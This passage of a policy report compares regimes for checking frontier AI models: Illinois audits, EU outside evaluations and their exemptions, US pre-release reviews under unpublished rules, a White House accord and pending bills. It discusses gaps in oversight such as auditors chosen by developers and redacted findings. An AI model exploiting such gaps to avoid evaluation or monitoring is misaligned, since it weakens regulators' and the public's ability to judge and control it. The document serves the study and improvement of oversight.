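Some of the law's other provisions may matter as much as the audit. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They also can't retaliate against employees who work on these risks and take concerns to the authorities. Those employees may alert a regulator months before the next annual audit. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, had detailed technical duties but little freedom to speak to the FAA.

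Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that Illinois's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

### Europe's outside tests and their exceptions

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and developers that don't sign it have to show that they meet the law in some other way.

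Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. The European evaluator tests the model, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks the company's conduct, so either could miss what the other finds. For example, an evaluator might discover that Heron helps with viruses but never learn that its developer ignored an employee's warning. An auditor might find the warning but not know whether it was correct.

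One of the code's two exceptions lets a developer skip the outside tests for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. This saves evaluators from repeating work on a model that has barely changed, but a series of such comparisons could produce the same drift as the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices.

A developer can also go without outside tests if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. A developer that finds no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic, given the shortage of evaluators, but it could also reward a developer for offering such poor pay or access that nobody applies.

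The law behind the code gives regulators stronger powers than Illinois does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. But the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a withdrawal might come too late if people had already downloaded an open-weight model or used a model to make a virus.

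### Federal tests under unpublished rules

The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that lets developers give federal agencies access to "covered frontier models" for testing up to 30 days before a wider release. President Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version. Newsday quotes him as worrying that that version might "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

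A review that used the full 30 days would last about 21 working days, roughly as long as the European code recommends for most outside tests. Newsday quotes a White House description of the order that refers to "cutting-edge cyber" capabilities, so it is unclear whether the process would cover a model like Heron, whose main danger is biological.

On 4 August, leading developers met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for these reviews. The government kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They can hardly prepare for a review without knowing what it involves. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked him to publish the framework and develop it in the open.

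There is a reasonable argument for keeping some details of the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a detailed hacking test could help hackers. But the government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the level of risk it considers too high while keeping the questions secret. Drug companies know what kind of evidence the FDA wants, and knowing this doesn't make their drugs work better in a trial.

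#### Whether voluntary testing became a veto

Over the summer, critics on the left and right came to see the federal reviews as close to compulsory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that Trump has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without clear authority from Congress. It says the White House sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when companies may release their models. The libertarian Cato Institute has made a similar complaint about the export controls behind the tests.

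A voluntary review works as a veto if ignoring the review would cost a developer more than the developer could gain from the release. Export controls or the loss of government contracts could easily cost Heron's developer more than $200 million. The developer might then hold the model back without being ordered to, and officials could truthfully say it had a choice.

It is hard to tell whether any given model went through a federal review. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it released the model 27 days later. That gap could be explained by a federal review of up to 30 days, or by the time OpenAI needed to finish its safeguards or get the model ready for customers. An outsider who can't see the framework or the correspondence has no good way to tell these explanations apart.

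Even if the government does have a veto in practice, it differs from the FDA's. The FDA's power comes from a statute, and when the agency rejects a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. A developer that fails an unpublished test can't easily show that the government was wrong, and the public can't tell whether the government refused for safety or political reasons.

The same worry applies to lenient decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that in 2025, AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI got an easier review, but public criteria would make that suspicion easier to test.

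### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

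American companies have a similar structure for auditing their accounts. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a committee of independent directors to choose a listed company's auditor and set its pay, and a public body to inspect the auditor's work. The accord requires the board committee only to oversee the auditors and read their reports. If the chief executive chooses the auditor, the committee may be relying on reports from someone who wants to please the chief executive.

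The words "auditor or evaluator" are also broad. An evaluator could satisfy the accord by testing for a few weeks through the developer's service, without examining how the company makes its decisions. That would be close to the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the White House announced on 3 December. Each has to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board review. So the auditors could start work a month before they have any standards to audit against. They might use the time to help write the standards, but then they would be checking rules they had helped to design.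 As Stan points out, they have no deadline for finishing.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump calling the accord "morally binding". He has talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that missed the December deadline would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. His displeasure could be a serious deterrent with this White House, but that depends on his continuing interest.

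Still, the accord could change what some companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside assessors, but Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had done so less consistently, and their new auditors may find more to criticise. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train AI models, haven't signed the accord, and neither have the Chinese developers whose open-weight models are only some months behind the best American ones.

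### The regimes compared

The four questions from the start of the report show how these arrangements differ from drug approval and aircraft certification.

| Regime | Who runs the tests? | Who chooses and pays the checker? | What may the checker see? | Who can stop the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The company | The FDA uses its own staff, partly funded by company fees | Trial plans, raw data, clinics and factories | The FDA, before or after sale |
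| US aircraft certification | Mostly the manufacturer | The FAA pays its own staff; the manufacturer pays the engineers who act for the FAA | Any design data the FAA asks for | The FAA, before or after sale |
| California and New York laws | The developer | The laws require no auditor | – | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer; the state can seek fines |
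| EU code of practice | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | The developer | The model, with enough access to test it | The developer before release; the European Commission can act afterwards |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer and federal agencies | The government uses its own staff | The model, up to 30 days before release | Formally the developer, but critics say the White House |
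| White House accord | The developer, with checks by its auditor | The developer | Whatever the company and its auditor agree | The developer |

Developers choose and pay the auditor in every AI regime that calls for a private one. The federal reviews avoid that conflict of interest, but they are the only regime in the table whose rules are secret. No AI regime yet combines a reviewer the developer didn't choose with criteria the public can read, the combination that makes drug approval credible.

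### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress could replace most of these arrangements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers the governance of frontier AI in its first part. It has the same date as Trump's executive order. Lawmakers circulate discussion drafts for comment before settling on a text, so its terms could still change a great deal.

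An earlier Senate bill would go further than any AI rules now in force in the United States. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty for breaking that rule would be at least $1 million a day. At that rate, Heron's developer would lose its $200 million gain within 200 days. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

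A federal law could also override the state laws. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump signed an order in December 2025 against what it calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. If Congress overrode these laws before 2028, the Illinois audit requirement would end before anyone had carried out an audit.

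Developers will be able to comply with Illinois's law by following a federal law, as long as that law is roughly as strict and includes independent audits. The White House accord wouldn't qualify because it doesn't require anything.

Some state bills would regulate the auditors or reward developers for using them. California's AB 1405 would set up the public register of AI auditors described earlier. In 2025, another California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it would also reduce the liability that makes them careful. If a lenient certificate cut what Heron's developer would pay after a disaster from $1 billion to $500 million, the developer would come out ahead whenever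 the chance of a flaw was below 40%, instead of 20%.

### What the companies propose

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry. Such a body could help supply the agreed criteria that are now missing, since the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the developers. But they would be writing the standards used to judge their own employers. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers are already taking over from regulators in setting the standards for their own systems. An industry body would be more convincing if outsiders could vote on its standards and publish their dissents.

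Dario Amodei's 12 September plan to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic is more about access than standards. Anthropic has since embedded a METR team, and Lilian Edwards and Maurice Chiodo's warnings about capture apply to it. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would reduce that risk, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Redactions may prevent even independent evaluators from sharing what they learn, as happened with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A second outside team could read the unredacted assessment and state publicly whether the redactions were justified. The Illinois law doesn't provide for that and relies on the developer's own explanation.

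The plan's larger weakness is that Anthropic can end it. An evaluator who knows this may avoid a fight over a minor finding to keep access for a major one. That may be sensible, but readers of a mild report couldn't tell that it had happened. The Illinois auditor has a legal right to the company's records, but only for an annual compliance audit. Congress or a state could combine legal protection with embedded access by giving embedded evaluators a fixed term that the company can't cut short.

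### Who counts as independent, and who can say no

The laws give little detail about who is qualified to audit. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could probably meet that test by bringing in a few specialists, while a small group of excellent researchers might struggle to show that it follows accepted auditing standards. The European code puts more weight on expertise in the particular risk and on keeping information secure, so an organisation could qualify under one set of rules but not the other.

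The rules on auditors' independence are just as unsettled. The Illinois ban on financial interests clearly rules out owning shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban covers an auditor that also sells the developer advice on its safety controls, much as Arthur Andersen sold consulting to Enron while auditing its accounts. The act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or require a waiting period before an auditor's employee takes a job with the developer. General auditing standards restrict some of these conflicts, but they were written for audits of company accounts.

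No regime in the table lets a private auditor stop a release. This may be right, since a veto would give a private firm enormous power over its clients and their competitors, and could expose the firm to ruinous lawsuits if it used the veto wrongly. In other industries, the auditor usually reports and a public authority decides. In American AI policy, the White House comes closest to being that authority, but its reviews don't depend on the auditors' reports.

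A law could also give auditors some influence without giving them a veto. It could, for example, require Heron's developer to wait until the auditor's findings had been public for two weeks before releasing the model. The developer could still release it after a bad report, but its board, its customers and the government would know about the problem first. Nobody would have to agree on a pass mark. The rule wouldn't affect a model the company was already using internally.

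### The case for leaving these questions open

Lawmakers have good reason not to settle everything yet, because any test they wrote into law today could be useless within a year. AI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network much sooner than the institute expected, so a law that relied on that test would have needed rewriting almost immediately.

Auditors are also in short supply. If every large developer needed a deep audit immediately, the firms most ready to provide one might have a standard checklist and no experience of frontier models. Their reports would look official, which would give developers a reason to defend the checklist against anything more demanding. By waiting until 2028, Illinois gives the field time to train people. Because Illinois refers to generally accepted standards and best practices, the content of an audit can also improve without a new vote in the legislature.

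Lawmakers can also learn something about which methods work by comparing regimes, for example if Europe's evaluators find problems that Illinois's auditors miss at the same companies. This would be the first such comparison for AI, though much rougher than the one in Gujarat because nobody assigned the companies at random.

The opposing view is that temporary arrangements tend to last. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that relying on voluntary commitments indefinitely could leave "no enforceable accountability to show for it" after a decade. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. The public may also have limited patience. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious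 harm.

The argument for waiting is strongest for pass marks and testing methods, which depend on unfinished research. It is much weaker for rules about who hires the auditor, whether the auditor may own shares or sell advice, how long developers must keep records, and who may read the full report. Other industries have decades of experience with those questions, and better tests of AI models wouldn't change the answers much.

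The delay also means that a developer releasing a new model every ten weeks would release seven or eight between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audit requirement. The state's emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the law by 1 January 2029, after at most one year of audits.
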